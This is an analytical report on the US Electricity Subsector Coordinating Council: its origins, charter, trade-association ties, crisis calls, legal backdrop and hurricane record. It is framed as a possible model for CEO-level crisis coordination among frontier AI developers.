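# The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council as a model of executive-level crisis coordination for frontier AI developers

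## What is the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, and who runs it?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC, or "the council") is a voluntary body of electric utility chief executives and trade association heads. It is the US electricity industry's main liaison with the federal government in preparing for and responding to national emergencies, such as a major hurricane or a cyberattack on the power grid. It has no regulatory power. The council has 27 members, two of whom represent Canadian companies, and three trade associations supply its staff. It took its present form in 2013.

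The council is also a possible model for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether their chief executives could use a similar body depends a good deal on who picks the council's members and what those members can commit their companies to do.

### The industry and the bodies around it

More than 3,200 organizations provided electricity in the United States in 2014–15, according to *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Critical Infrastructure* (2015), a report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC). The other industry figures here come from the same report and are about as old. The president appoints NIAC's members, mostly senior business people, to advise on the security of essential services.

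Investor-owned utilities, which are private companies with shareholders, serve about three quarters of all customers. Most of the other providers are small. More than 2,000 are public power utilities, which belong to cities and other local communities. About 900 are rural electric cooperatives, which belong to the customers they serve and account for about 12 percent of electricity sales. Investor-owned utilities and all remaining providers make up only about 300 of the 3,200. The federal government also sells power, through the Tennessee Valley Authority and four power marketing administrations. Competitive power suppliers own close to 40 percent of the country's generating capacity.

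Authority over these companies is just as scattered. State commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulate the rates of investor-owned utilities, while locally elected boards generally set rates for public utilities and cooperatives. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the large plants and high-voltage lines, but not for the local wires that storms tend to bring down. So no company can speak for the industry, and no agency supervises all of it. The companies are still tied together because their networks connect and trouble on one can spread to the next. They have also lent each other repair crews for decades.

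The council represents the electricity industry within a wider federal system for critical infrastructure. The government designates 16 parts of the economy, such as water and financial services, as critical infrastructure sectors. The owners and operators in a sector can form a sector coordinating council, a self-governed body through which they deal with government. One federal agency, the sector risk management agency, leads the government's work with the sector; for energy, it is the Department of Energy (DOE). Agencies with a stake in the sector meet in a government coordinating council, the counterpart of the industry's council. Energy has two industry councils, one for oil and natural gas and one for electricity, which is why the electricity council's name includes "subsector".

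Both of them have the same government counterpart, the Energy Sector Government Coordinating Council. Under its revised charter (2019), a DOE assistant secretary chairs the council and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency co-chairs it. The members include the National Security Council, the FBI, the Defense Department, associations of state officials and several Canadian bodies. The council takes no votes, and its actions don't bind any agency. Its members send representatives of roughly director rank. Utility chief executives had organized themselves to reach more senior officials, and they met with secretaries and deputy secretaries separately.

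The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC operates, passes threat warnings among utilities and between them and the government. The council coordinates with the center but does not run it.

### From a guidance committee to a council of chief executives

In May 2008, an Electricity Sector Coordinating Council already gave guidance to the information-sharing center, but chief executives did not yet lead it. NERC's trustees discussed the council that month, according to minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda* (2008). They thought its role appropriate but found that the arrangement lacked "executive-level participation". They resolved to put a steering group of seven above the council: one NERC trustee, NERC's chief executive, and five CEO-level executives from the industry.

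Some utility chief executives already had a formal role in the plans before an outside panel called for their involvement in 2010, so the usual story that they arrived only afterward slightly oversimplifies. Their role was narrow, however. The steering group was to direct a committee tied to NERC, which by then also enforced rules on the same companies. Nothing in the resolution connected the five executives with cabinet officials. The older council was still producing plans in November 2010, when NERC's "Critical Infrastructure Strategic Roadmap" was before its trustees for approval.

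A few weeks before that, in October 2010, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *A Framework for Establishing Critical Infrastructure Resilience Goals* (2010) called for something more. Michael Wallace, vice chairman and chief operating officer of the power company Constellation Energy, co-led the work. His group recruited executives from across the industry and spent a day working through a hypothetical extreme disaster on Baltimore Gas and Electric's network. It then brought senior utility people together to discuss the gaps the exercise had exposed.

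NIAC's first recommendation was that the White House open "an executive-level dialogue" with the chief executives of the electricity and nuclear industries. The dialogue would use an existing forum and cover the respective roles of the private and public sectors in dealing with high-impact risks, especially rare ones. NIAC wanted chief executives involved because existing partnerships between industry and government brought in useful experts, but most of them could not make decisions for other parts of their own companies and had little influence over their chief executives.

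That proposal was more modest than what followed. NIAC did not ask for a new institution, and this recommendation gave the executives no role in running a disaster response. The second recommendation came closest, asking chief executives to lead the writing of an industry-wide plan for a major national disaster after NIAC found none.

NIAC's fourth recommendation, which the council did not grow out of, urged every sector to consider the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear industry set up that institute after the Three Mile Island accident. It evaluates nuclear plants and shares the results confidentially within the industry, which makes chief executives answer to their peers for poor performance. The electricity council is a forum for discussion and coordination, and its charters contain no similar system for evaluating performance.

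The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) shortens its founding recommendation when quoting it in a brochure. The brochure describes a dialogue about the roles and responsibilities "of the private sector", omitting the words "and public" and the clause about an existing forum. This may just be careless editing, but a reader of the brochure would not know that NIAC had included the government's duties as well as the industry's.

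The same brochure contains the council's own account of what happened next:

- In July 2012 an informal group of utility chief executives met Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano.
- In September 2012 the industry received a classified briefing.
- In January 2013 a Joint Electric Executive Committee convened, with a commitment to meet the deputy secretaries of both departments every quarter.
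- That committee later became the council in its present form, with a charter of August 2013.

Hurricane Sandy cannot have started this process, although people often link the two. It struck the northeastern United States at the end of October 2012, after the first two of these steps. The 2013 charter traces the council's mission to NIAC's recommendation and cites a presidential directive on critical infrastructure and an executive order on cybersecurity, but does not mention the storm.

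Sandy seems to have added natural disasters to the work of an effort whose early milestone was a classified briefing. In an April 2026 brochure, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council says that after the storm it committed, with DOE, to building a coordinated process for natural disasters. Judging by the dates, the storm may also have sped up the creation of the January 2013 committee, but the council does not claim this in its own history.

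### The 2023 charter

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has 27 seats under its current rules, the *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter*, which the co-chairs approved in May 2023. Six make up an executive committee of three co-chairs and the heads of three trade associations: the Edison Electric Institute (EEI) for investor-owned utilities, the American Public Power Association (APPA) for public ones, and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) for cooperatives. The remaining 21 go to other executives, including one for the American Clean Power Association and two for Electricity Canada.

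| Association | Co-chairs | Association heads | Further executives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEI (investor-owned) | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| APPA (public power) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| NRECA (cooperatives) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Electricity Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| American Clean Power Association | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 21 | 27 |

EEI's side therefore holds 14 of the 27 seats, a bare majority. Investor-owned utilities have a much larger share of customers than that but a far smaller share of companies, so whether the split looks fair depends on which share one thinks should count. The majority may not matter much in practice, because the charter contains no procedure for votes among the members, and the executive committee, where the three big associations have two seats each, develops the topics the council takes up.

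The associations control who sits on the council. The head of each association appoints the co-chair from its part of the industry, reviews that choice every two years, appoints the other executives who represent its members, and fills vacancies. Neither the companies nor the government choose members, although the executive committee submits the charter to DOE, which affirms that the council reflects the sector. The associations also staff the secretariat, which arranges the council's dealings with the E-ISAC and the government and passes news to the rest of the industry. In April 2026 the secretariat had seven people, three from APPA and two each from EEI and NRECA.

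The co-chairs at that date were Bill Fehrman of American Electric Power, Thomas Kent of Nebraska Public Power District and Duane Highley of Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association. The other members included the heads of both Southern Company and the Wakefield Municipal Gas & Light Department. Members have no term limits, and some serve for a long time. On the roster that the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2016) published ten years earlier, Highley was already a co-chair, then for an Arkansas cooperative, and Fehrman was a member for MidAmerican Energy. This continuity probably helps the council, which depends on people knowing whom to call.

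The charter also has a filter to keep the agenda short. Strictly, it governs when the executive committee may set up a subcommittee, working group or "tiger team" (a temporary group for one urgent problem), but most of the council's detailed work happens in such groups. The issue must be one that no more appropriate organization is handling or can handle, and trade associations count as such organizations. It must then meet at least one of four tests:

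- It is a national-level disaster or a threat to critical electricity infrastructure that could have a national impact or affect the resilience of the system.
- It requires engagement with senior levels of the federal government.
- It requires the engagement or leadership of chief executives.
- It is national in scope. A regional matter qualifies only if it affects national security or could call for a national response.

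The filter is looser than it looks, because passing one test is enough and almost anything that chief executives care about could pass the third. The requirement that nobody else can do the job is more restrictive. Each group must also follow a written statement of goals and have an end date.

The full council must meet at least once a year, with ten business days' notice where possible. The co-chairs can call a meeting at short notice to prepare for or respond to an event of national significance. In practice it has met more often. NIAC counted three meetings a year in 2015, and a working group of chief operating officers, chief information officers and similar executives held monthly calls in between.

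Much of this differs from the council's *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* of August 2013. That charter provided for 30 seats, two vice chairs and a single chair, a post that rotated among the three kinds of utility. By 2016 the council listed three co-chairs. The 2013 charter had no topic filter and no provision for emergency meetings at short notice. It also provided for a steering committee of nine, with seats for NERC, the organizations that operate regional grids, the independent power producers, the nuclear industry's association and NIAC.

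None of those five seats remains. Under the 2023 charter, NERC, the grid operators and others may take part as non-voting advisors. Nearly every seat now belongs to a utility or a trade association, which presumably makes agreement easier. The change also removed the two members, NERC and NIAC, that represented neither utilities nor trade associations, and it raised EEI's share from 14 of 30 seats to 14 of 27.

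### What the council cannot do

The council cannot make rules, fine companies, or order utilities to send crews, share data or spend money. Participation is voluntary. The charter encourages members to voice differing views and has no mechanism for holding a company to a common decision. The government council cannot bind its own agencies either, so an agreement between the two councils is a statement of intent.

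A chief executive who makes a promise at a council meeting can commit only their own company, and their authority to do so comes from their job, not from the council. The council can pass requests through the associations to the roughly three thousand providers without a seat, but it can't require them to comply. Utilities do have binding reliability and security obligations, but these come from NERC and from federal and state regulators. Because these bodies already regulate the industry heavily, the voluntary council has never had to enforce rules itself.

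### Why chief executives?

If the council has no power, its influence must come mostly from its members' rank. NIAC argued, most fully in the 2015 report, that rank matters because chief executives set priorities, assign money and people, and hold subordinates to account for results. A security manager who learns of a new threat has to persuade several layers of management before anything happens, while a chief executive can act immediately. Rank also helps with access to government, since a cabinet secretary will make time for a group of chief executives but is less likely to do so for their deputies. NIAC reported that once the chief executives took part, agencies sent their most capable people too.

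The evidence for this is thinner than the argument. NIAC relied on three episodes.

The first is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. According to NIAC, the council convened chief executives to share what they knew, and companies across the industry then acted quickly. NIAC gave no figures for how quickly they acted and did not compare them with companies in industries whose chief executives did not meet. Any company with a competent security team had reason to fix Heartbleed quickly even without such a meeting.

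During Hurricane Sandy, the requests that reached the government from the field were often confusing or contradictory. An unnamed administration official told NIAC that chief executives on the phone "cut to the heart" of the issue and said what they needed to restore power. This account is believable and comes from the government side, but it is one person's recollection of a storm that came before the council existed in its current form. If anything, it shows that chief executives are useful in a crisis with or without a standing body.

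The best of the three is GridEx II, an exercise that NERC ran in November 2013 around a simulated cyber and physical attack on the grid. More than 2,000 people took part. Afterwards, 31 chief executives and senior officials worked through the decisions only they could make. According to NIAC, this session revealed that some of their assumptions were wrong. For example, the industry had no stockpile of large transformers, so their destruction would mean long outages over a wide area. The session led to ten recommendations, which became the joint agenda of the council and the government, and to work on a program for replacing transformers faster. Here, at least, a meeting of senior people led them to take up a specific problem, though NIAC did not measure whether the transformer program improved much as a result.

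NIAC acknowledged that the engagement began to "bog down" early on because participants were adding actions to the agenda faster than they completed them. Even later, both industry and government struggled to find staff for the follow-up. Chief executives can make decisions quickly, but they do not write the plans or test the equipment, so their council will stall without people below them to carry out what they agree to. The industry used the monthly working group to do this work.

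One official also told NIAC that the model did not work for oil and gas. Most companies in that business are international, which made it hard to bring their chief executives together, and antitrust law constrains their dealings with each other more. Coordination is easier for utilities, because most are regulated monopolies in their own territories and share a grid they all need to protect. Whatever success the electricity sector has had with CEO-level coordination may therefore owe a lot to the industry's structure.

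NIAC's praise also calls for caution because NIAC was not an outside judge: the 2013 charter gave it a seat on the coordinating council. Wallace, who had helped lead the 2010 study, also chaired the 2015 one, and by May 2016 he held NIAC's seat. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Meeting Minutes for the March 20, 2015 Quarterly Business Meeting* (2015) list Constance Lau as leader of the discussion of the 2015 recommendations, and the coordinating council's 2016 roster lists her for Hawaiian Electric Industries. The 2015 report called the electricity industry the best current example of chief executives working with the federal government. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) then told readers that NIAC considered it a model for other sectors. These ties don't make the praise false, but they do mean that the two endorsements are closer to a single endorsement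 from people who helped build the coordinating council.

### A "non-advocacy" body with lobbyists for staff

In its 2023 charter, the council describes itself as a "non-advocacy" organization, a phrase that was not in the 2013 version. The description is odd because EEI, APPA and NRECA all lobby, and their heads hold half the seats on the executive committee, appoint almost everyone else, and lend the council its entire staff. Influencing public policy is a large part of why these associations exist, and EEI's mission statement, as reproduced by NIAC, begins with "advocating public policy". Daily Energy Insider's *Energy infrastructure security requires continuous industry-government collaboration* describes an EEI official who also served as the council's secretary.

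The council's tasks are not clearly separate from advocacy either. Under the same charter, it gives the government input on how policies and programs would affect the industry, and it promotes "unity of message" across the sector. Edison Electric Institute's *Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC)* describes support for "policy- and public affairs-related activities" that make the grid more reliable. NIAC said one benefit of the arrangement was that it helped gather expertise for speaking to Congress. According to a summary in *Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC)*, from the trade publication RTO Insider, the council has discussed how the industry could deploy new federal funding. A utility that tells DOE which regulations will slow its repairs is giving useful advice, but it may also be asking for a favor.

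Critics of the industry mostly target the associations. The *Utility Trade Association Tracker* (2026), published in September by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, shows which investor-owned utilities fund and help lead the groups that influence Congress and federal agencies. The same complaint could reasonably extend to the council. If the associations are lobbies, the council gives their leaders and appointees regular private access to senior officials on national security, a subject where few outsiders can follow the discussion or object to it. Goodwill from a well-run storm response could help the industry in an argument about rates or environmental rules a month later. Customers, consumer advocates and environmental groups have no seat on the council.

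In 2015, NIAC addressed the government's side of this worry, acknowledging that officials are "inherently wary" of trade associations because they lobby. Its answer is the best available statement of the industry's case. The associations also work on technical standards and emergency response, and they can pool staff for a joint effort when each company's own people are busy running the company. Small utilities lack the resources to take part regularly on their own, so without the associations, large utilities would dominate the council. NIAC proposed that the associations keep lobbying separate from their other work, and that both sides accept that the same organization can do both.

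The practical part of this answer is strong. Somebody has to staff the council, and it is hard to see who besides the trade associations could reach thousands of utilities. The topic filter also helps, because it sends issues that a trade association can handle back to that association. The claim that the council does not lobby in the ordinary sense is plausible, since an industry with three experienced lobbies has little need to run its campaigns through a fourth body.

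The separation between coordination and advocacy would be more convincing if different people did the two jobs. The charter does not define advocacy, has no rule on conflicts of interest, and reserves no seat for anyone outside the industry. "Non-advocacy" is best read as a promise about how members will behave in council meetings, and it gives no assurance that they are independent of their companies' political interests. A documented case in which the council used its crisis access to win a commercial favor would be much stronger evidence against it than shared personnel, but a charter like this one would do little to prevent such a case or bring it to light. DOE's affirmation, the only outside check in the charter, concerns whether the council reflects the sector, so a council that lobbies could still pass.

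## What does the council do when a crisis begins?

In a crisis, the council puts utility chief executives on regular calls with senior federal officials. In a June 2017 fact sheet, the ESCC listed three jobs for itself during an incident: to provide situational awareness (a shared, current picture of what has happened), align what the industry and the government tell the public, and serve as the counterpart for government executives; it did not list repairing the grid.

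The council follows the ESCC Playbook, a framework for senior industry and government executives. According to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's April 2026 brochure, the playbook covers a "steady state" and a "crisis state", and sets out roles for the members and for the organizations that do the operational work. The ESCC (2023) reports that it updates the playbook every year, tests it in exercises and uses it in real events.

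Two plans show most of the steps, which the brochures do not list. The *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), covers severe outages that last more than 72 hours. The American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Playbook* (2024) guides community-owned utilities in helping each other.

### How a response starts

The council considers itself in a crisis state when an incident meets three conditions, which FEMA gives in a footnote:

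- The response needs the industry and the federal government to engage at national level.
- The event has regional or national significance.
- It exceeds what the industry's private or public bodies can normally handle, for example in resources, communication or coordination.

The last condition rules out most outages. Even a storm that blacks out much of a state doesn't meet it if the local utilities can cope with the crews they would normally borrow. None of the conditions specifies a number of customers or hours, so somebody has to judge whether an incident qualifies. Relying on judgment is probably sensible for a body that may face a hurricane one year and a cyberattack the next, but it makes it hard for an outsider to say afterwards that the council should have acted.

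EEI has a separate designation, the "National Response Event", for emergencies in which it allocates its members' available crews across the whole country. A committee of utility executives decides when to use it.

First, the council's secretariat contacts the council's leaders, the E-ISAC and its government liaisons to request the activation of a joint government-industry coordination group. The co-chairs can also call a meeting at short notice. If forecasters expect a storm, all this can happen before there is any damage. FEMA lists coordination through the council among the steps that utilities take once a threat is elevated or credible. At the same stage, DOE begins holding its own calls and sharing situation reports with the industry and the states.

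Parts of FEMA's plan are probably older than its date. In it, the secretariat contacts a steering committee that the council's May 2023 charter had already dropped, and one of its opening pages carries a draft marking from January 2017. The order of the steps may well still be right, but the names of the bodies involved are less reliable.

### The calls

During events large enough to need national coordination, the American Public Power Association sends its national coordinator to six kinds of call:

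- a "unity of effort and message" call between industry and government
- a call for chief executives, led by the council
- a call among the electricity, finance and telecommunications sectors
- a FEMA video conference
- a call with FEMA's National Business Emergency Operations Center, which collects reports from more than 500 large companies
- a FEMA call for public affairs staff.

The council conducts its own business mainly on the first two. The American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Playbook* (2021) describes separate calls for effort and message, which seem to have merged into one between 2021 and 2024. The association also holds a daily call for its own network, with an agenda that includes a summary of the previous day's council calls. This suggests that the council's calls are also daily in a large event, although neither edition gives a fixed schedule for them.

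Chief executives are the top layer of this arrangement, and a diagram in slides from the ESCC (2019) places them opposite senior federal officials. Groups below them handle crews, spare equipment, cyber threats, public affairs and contacts with other sectors, and keep the chief executives informed. DOE holds its own calls in parallel. By the time a chief executive joins a call, others should already have worked out what the companies need.

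FEMA considers the expected length of an outage the most critical information. The special measures for a long outage do not apply if it will last less than seven days. Whether they apply to an outage of one to two weeks depends on the place, because conditions deteriorate faster in cities than in the countryside. If the outage will last more than 30 days, the government has to plan for the full consequences, including moving people elsewhere. Utilities estimate the length, and DOE passes the estimate to FEMA along with outage counts by county, damage assessments, fuel stocks and obstacles such as a lack of housing for repair workers.

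Utilities also need information from the government. They need to know which hospitals and water plants officials want reconnected first, which roads and ports are open, whether crews can cross the Canadian border quickly, and what credentials they need to enter a closed area. They also need to know which waivers are in force and whom to ask about them.

Government officials and utility executives also coordinate their public messages. FEMA expects federal officials to give the public the industry's estimates of when power will return. If a utility says five days and a governor says two weeks, families can't sensibly decide whether to leave. Agreeing on the message beforehand avoids that, but officials who have spent a week agreeing on statements with utility executives may be slower to say in public that a utility is doing badly.

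The charter has no procedure for standing down, but the definition of a crisis state implies that the state should end once the industry can handle the remaining work by normal means. The American Public Power Association has a more practical rule for its own daily call, which continues until no utility has unmet needs or local coordinators can manage what is left. As restoration nears completion, the call may include only the coordinators still requesting or sending help. The council may do something similar.

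COVID-19 led to a much longer response, with no physical damage to repair. The council set up a tiger team early in 2020 that drew more than 300 volunteers from the electricity, gas and nuclear industries, Canada and the federal government. According to the council, the team produced a guide for utilities within days and went through ten versions of it. Daily Energy Insider's *ESCC crucial link between government, electric power industry during COVID-19 crisis* describes calls with senior officials twice a week. The main problems were keeping control centers and power plants running, getting workers into quarantined areas, allowing utilities to keep lending each other crews, and obtaining supplies. The work continued through later variants, with twelve teams on separate issues by the council's count. The guide seems to have been useful, since other sectors adapted it, but the praise for it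 comes from the council's own brochures, and nobody has shown that the power supply would have suffered without it.

### The work that belongs to others

A long outage involves many organizations, and it is easy to credit the council with work that others do. FEMA's plan and the ordinary division of labor in the industry give roughly this picture:

| Body | Main job in a long outage |
|---|---|
| Utilities | Repair the damage and keep operational control of restoration |
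| Grid operators | Balance supply and demand on the high-voltage system |
| E-ISAC | Collect and analyze incident data, and send out threat warnings |
| Department of Energy | Lead the federal energy response and coordinate federal support for restoration |
| FEMA | Coordinate federal lifesaving and life-sustaining aid, such as food and shelter |
| The council | Connect chief executives with senior officials |

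The federal government divides its disaster work into numbered support functions, and DOE does its part through Emergency Support Function 12, which covers energy. According to FEMA's *Emergency Support Function #12* (2016), response teams go to the affected area as needed once the Department of Homeland Security or FEMA activates the function, and representatives join FEMA's national and regional coordination centers and its field offices. A team leader at the regional center coordinates assignments until the field response has its own unified structure, then hands over to a team leader in the field.

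So the council has no authority over this system and is not part of its chain of command. DOE can run Emergency Support Function 12 without the council, and presumably does for a moderate storm. FEMA may set up a planning cell at its national center to anticipate the effects of an outage, and representatives of the council and the trade associations may join it if the Energy Secretary decides that their help is required. Affected utilities can also have staff in the field offices to help decide which needs come first.

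### What a call between executives can settle

Staff settle most requests. Under FEMA's plan, the energy team coordinates requests for fuel waivers, and the transportation team helps put relief from transport rules into effect. A call between chief executives and cabinet-level officials is useful when nobody on the staff calls has the authority to decide a request, or when agencies disagree.

The ESCC (2016) said that coordination among executives helps with allocating resources and with "support for deviation from standard procedures". Such support often means that an agency agrees to suspend a rule temporarily. The Department of Energy (2022) notes that agencies may waive some energy safety and security standards during an emergency to speed up restoration.

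This kind of permission matters most to investor-owned utilities, because the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, does not normally provide aid to them. FEMA makes rare, brief exceptions for lifesaving or life-sustaining work that a state or local government requests. City-owned and cooperative utilities are eligible for public assistance. An investor-owned utility therefore has more reason to ask the federal government for a waiver, a road closure or an escort than for money.

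For example, convoys of repair trucks may need exemptions from federal transport rules and from the rules of each state they cross. FEMA lists the suspension of highway rules among the decisions that may have to go to senior officials, and it expects them to consider whether deliveries are late, how many hours a waiver would save, and how it would affect other sectors. A chief executive can raise the problem with a cabinet secretary, but staff have to supply this evidence. The secretary also can't waive a state's rules, so a call with the secretary may solve only part of the problem.

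Moving a large transformer is harder, because it can involve railroads, roads and waterways. The ESCC says that by June 2017 it had worked with the government and other sectors to write a guide for emergency moves. Writing a guide is arguably a better use of senior people than a crisis call, because once they have agreed on a procedure, staff can follow it next time without asking them.

After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, President Trump authorized the federal government to pay the full cost of 180 days of emergency work. Only the president could make that decision, so a staff call could not have settled it. The industry thanked him in *Electric Power Industry Thanks President Trump for His Commitment of Resources* (PR Newswire, 2017), but the release does not show that a call between chief executives and officials led to the decision. Puerto Rico's government also had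 every reason to ask for full federal funding.

The published accounts of these cases do not trace any request from a chief executives' call to an official's decision. Such calls plausibly speed things up, because the people on them have the authority to decide. The direct evidence for this is mostly recollection, such as the official's remark to NIAC about Hurricane Sandy.

FEMA's plan gives industry leaders a voice in one important decision, which is how to settle disputes over scarce resources or what to restore first. The Energy Secretary decides, in coordination with FEMA's national center and "in consultation with the electricity industry". That passage does not require the consultation to go through the council, but the council is probably the quickest way to consult three thousand companies.

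### The orders that stand behind the requests

The council is voluntary, but the Energy Secretary has compulsory powers over the same companies. The two main powers come from the Federal Power Act.

Section 202(c) applies when the Secretary determines that an emergency exists, such as a jump in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. The Secretary can then order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, or to connect their systems temporarily. The president does not have to declare an emergency first. If an order conflicts with an environmental law, it can last no more than 90 days, although the Secretary can renew it. A utility or grid operator may ask for an order itself, because an order can let a power plant exceed its pollution limits without legal penalty.

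Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is for rarer and more hostile events. Once the president finds that a "grid security emergency" exists, the Secretary can order emergency measures to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure, including infrastructure that serves important defense sites. FEMA lists the threats covered as cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic disturbances (solar storms that disrupt the grid) and physical attacks. The list does not include ordinary hurricanes. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

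Only section 215A gives the council a formal role. Before issuing an order under that section, the Secretary must consult the council as far as the nature and urgency of the emergency allow. The same requirement covers NERC, the owners and operators of the infrastructure, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and the governments of Canada and Mexico, among others. The consultation is about how to carry out the measures, and the council has no veto. In a fast-moving attack, the Secretary might have no time to consult. Section 202(c) does not require the Secretary to consult the council, and it allows the Secretary to act without notice or a hearing.

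These powers probably make the voluntary calls work better. A chief executive who refuses a reasonable request from the Energy Secretary knows that an order could follow. The Secretary also has a reason to ask first, because the companies know their own equipment and a badly drafted order could make an outage worse. I would not put too much weight on this, since customers and state regulators also press utilities to restore power. But the council is not proof that executives will cooperate in a crisis when nobody can compel them.

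### The playbook for three sectors

A failure in electricity, communications or finance can cause failures in the other two. Repair crews need phones and data links to coordinate their work, but cell towers that lose grid power may run for only hours or a few days on backup batteries and generators. Banks need electricity to move money, including the money utilities pay and receive.

The council began to deal with this in 2016, when it appointed chief executives as liaisons to five other sectors: communications, financial services, transportation, water, and gas distribution. In June 2017 it announced that it would form a Strategic Infrastructure Coordinating Council with the communications and financial councils. In this joint council, a small group of senior executives would agree on priorities, write and rehearse joint plans, and act as a single point of contact for the government.

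It is unclear whether this body ever took the form the council planned. The ESCC (2023) does not use the name, and more than five years after the announcement it still describes executives from the three sectors as coming together to identify priorities. By then, however, a "tri-sector playbook" covered how the three could work together in major incidents. The American Public Power Association's crisis list also included the call among the three sectors in both 2021 and 2024, so the arrangement has at least become part of one association's routine.

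The council publicly describes the joint playbook in a single sentence. That sentence does not explain who can activate the playbook, or who decides which site gets a generator that a bank's data center and a telephone exchange both need. The council's April 2026 brochure does not mention the playbook. Cooperation among the three sectors seems to have produced a regular call and a shared plan, which is much less than the standing council of executives the industry announced in 2017.

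## What does the council's record in hurricanes show?

Most of the council's public record concerns hurricanes. The ESCC lists 16 press releases from 2017 to 2024 on its website, and 13 are about a hurricane or its aftermath. If chief executives speed up recovery by talking to senior officials, the effect should be easiest to see in hurricanes.

After the four mainland hurricanes in the table below, utilities took from five and a half days to nearly three weeks to restore power to about 95 percent of customers. In Puerto Rico they took between five and eleven months. The council was active in all five cases, so its involvement can't explain the difference. Repair crews restored the power, and utilities had been lending each other crews for decades before the council existed.

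### How utilities lend each other crews

A utility damaged by a storm can borrow line workers and specialized equipment from companies outside the storm's path through formal mutual assistance agreements, according to the Government Accountability Office's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019). The agreements are voluntary, and the damaged utility starts the process by requesting help. The American Public Power Association (2024) also sends crews and materials through its network when an affected utility asks for them.

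An investor-owned utility usually requests crews through a regional mutual assistance group, in which neighboring companies have agreed in advance how to share them. The utility estimates the damage, or predicts it if the storm hasn't arrived, and works out how many line workers, tree trimmers and damage assessors it will need. The other members say whom they can spare. The group then divides the available crews among the utilities that requested them, taking travel time into account, and asks other regions for more if it runs short. In the largest emergencies, EEI's national process replaces regional allocation.

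City-owned utilities and cooperatives have their own mutual aid networks, but crews also help utilities outside their own network. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, public power crews also helped some of the largest investor-owned utilities, according to the American Public Power Association.

Crews drive their own bucket trucks to the area, often before landfall if the forecast is clear enough. The host utility has to find them beds, meals and fuel, which is a substantial operation for several thousand people. It also briefs them on safety, assigns their work and decides the order of repairs. Visiting crews normally keep their own foremen, but the host stays in charge because it knows its network and which lines are live. Afterward the lending utility bills the host for its costs. A utility therefore has to be able to house and pay for visiting crews, which mattered a great deal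 in Puerto Rico.

The council does not run any of this. In its June 2017 fact sheet, the ESCC said that crews are allocated through the separate programs of the three kinds of utility.

### Five cases compared

The figures in this table come from federal agencies, mainly from the situation reports that DOE publishes during a storm. Times are measured from landfall.

| Storm | Most customers without power | Restoration workforce | Time to restore about 95 percent | What the council did |
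|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irma and Maria, Puerto Rico (2017) | About 1.5 million, the whole island | No comparable total | Between 5 and 11 months | Worked with federal agencies from the first week |
| Michael (2018) | 1.7 million | Over 36,000 | More than 9 days | Publicized progress |
| Ida, Louisiana (2021) | 1.08 million | Over 27,000 | 15 to 19 days | Issued a statement the day after landfall |
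| Helene (2024) | 4.6 million | At least 50,000 | 11 to 12 days | Held regular calls, starting before landfall |
| Milton (2024) | 3.4 million | More than 50,000 | About 5.5 days | Continued the calls, one with the president |

The table omits Sandy, in October 2012, because the council did not yet exist in its present form. Sandy left more than 8 million customers without power, and some people on Long Island and in New Jersey waited about two weeks for it to return. Utility chief executives were already on the phone to senior officials during the storm, which weakens Sandy as a "before" case for comparison. The 2017 row covers only the worst part of that season. It leaves out Irma, which cut power to more than 6 million customers in Florida, where crews restored service to most of them within days.

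The workforce column includes the affected utilities' own workers as well as outside help. The 36,000 people in the Department of Energy's *Situation Report* (2018) on Michael include those utilities' crews and contractors along with mutual assistance workers, and the industry counts the same way. These totals therefore don't show how many people a utility borrowed.

The percentage of customers restored depends heavily on the total used as the denominator. T&D World's *Power Restored to 95% of Customers After Hurricane Michael* reports that utilities had restored power to more than 2.6 million customers, about 95 percent of those affected, less than a week after the storm. The council put the same percentage in the title of a press release on October 16, 2018. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistics agency, reported a lower share, 93 percent, for October 19 in *Hurricane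 Michael caused 1.7 million electricity outages in the Southeast United States* (2018).

Most of the gap comes from using different customer totals as the base. The industry's figures imply a total of about 2.7 million, a million more than EIA's. The counts of customers still without power also differ. The industry's count was about 131,000 on or before October 16, while DOE's was 172,511 on October 17.

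The council also used a running total for Helene. On October 1, 2024, it said crews had restored power to 73.6 percent of the nearly 6 million customers affected, the American Public Power Association reported. That left about 1.6 million without power. Measured against DOE's peak of 4.6 million customers out, about 66 percent had been restored. Both bases are valid, but a running total includes customers who got power back before the peak and may count some customers twice. It will nearly always make the industry look faster, so a fair comparison between storms has to use the same method for each.

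### What slowed the mainland repairs

Ida shows how much the physical damage matters. It came ashore in Louisiana on August 29, 2021, as a Category 4 storm. According to EIA's *Hurricane Ida caused at least 1.2 million electricity customers to lose power* (2021), the local utility Entergy estimated that the storm damaged 30,000 poles, compared with 17,000 for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. By September 13, crews had restored power to 85 percent of Louisiana's customers. By September 17, the figure was 96 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Ida and Nicholas Update #18* (2021), even though a second hurricane had caused some new outages.

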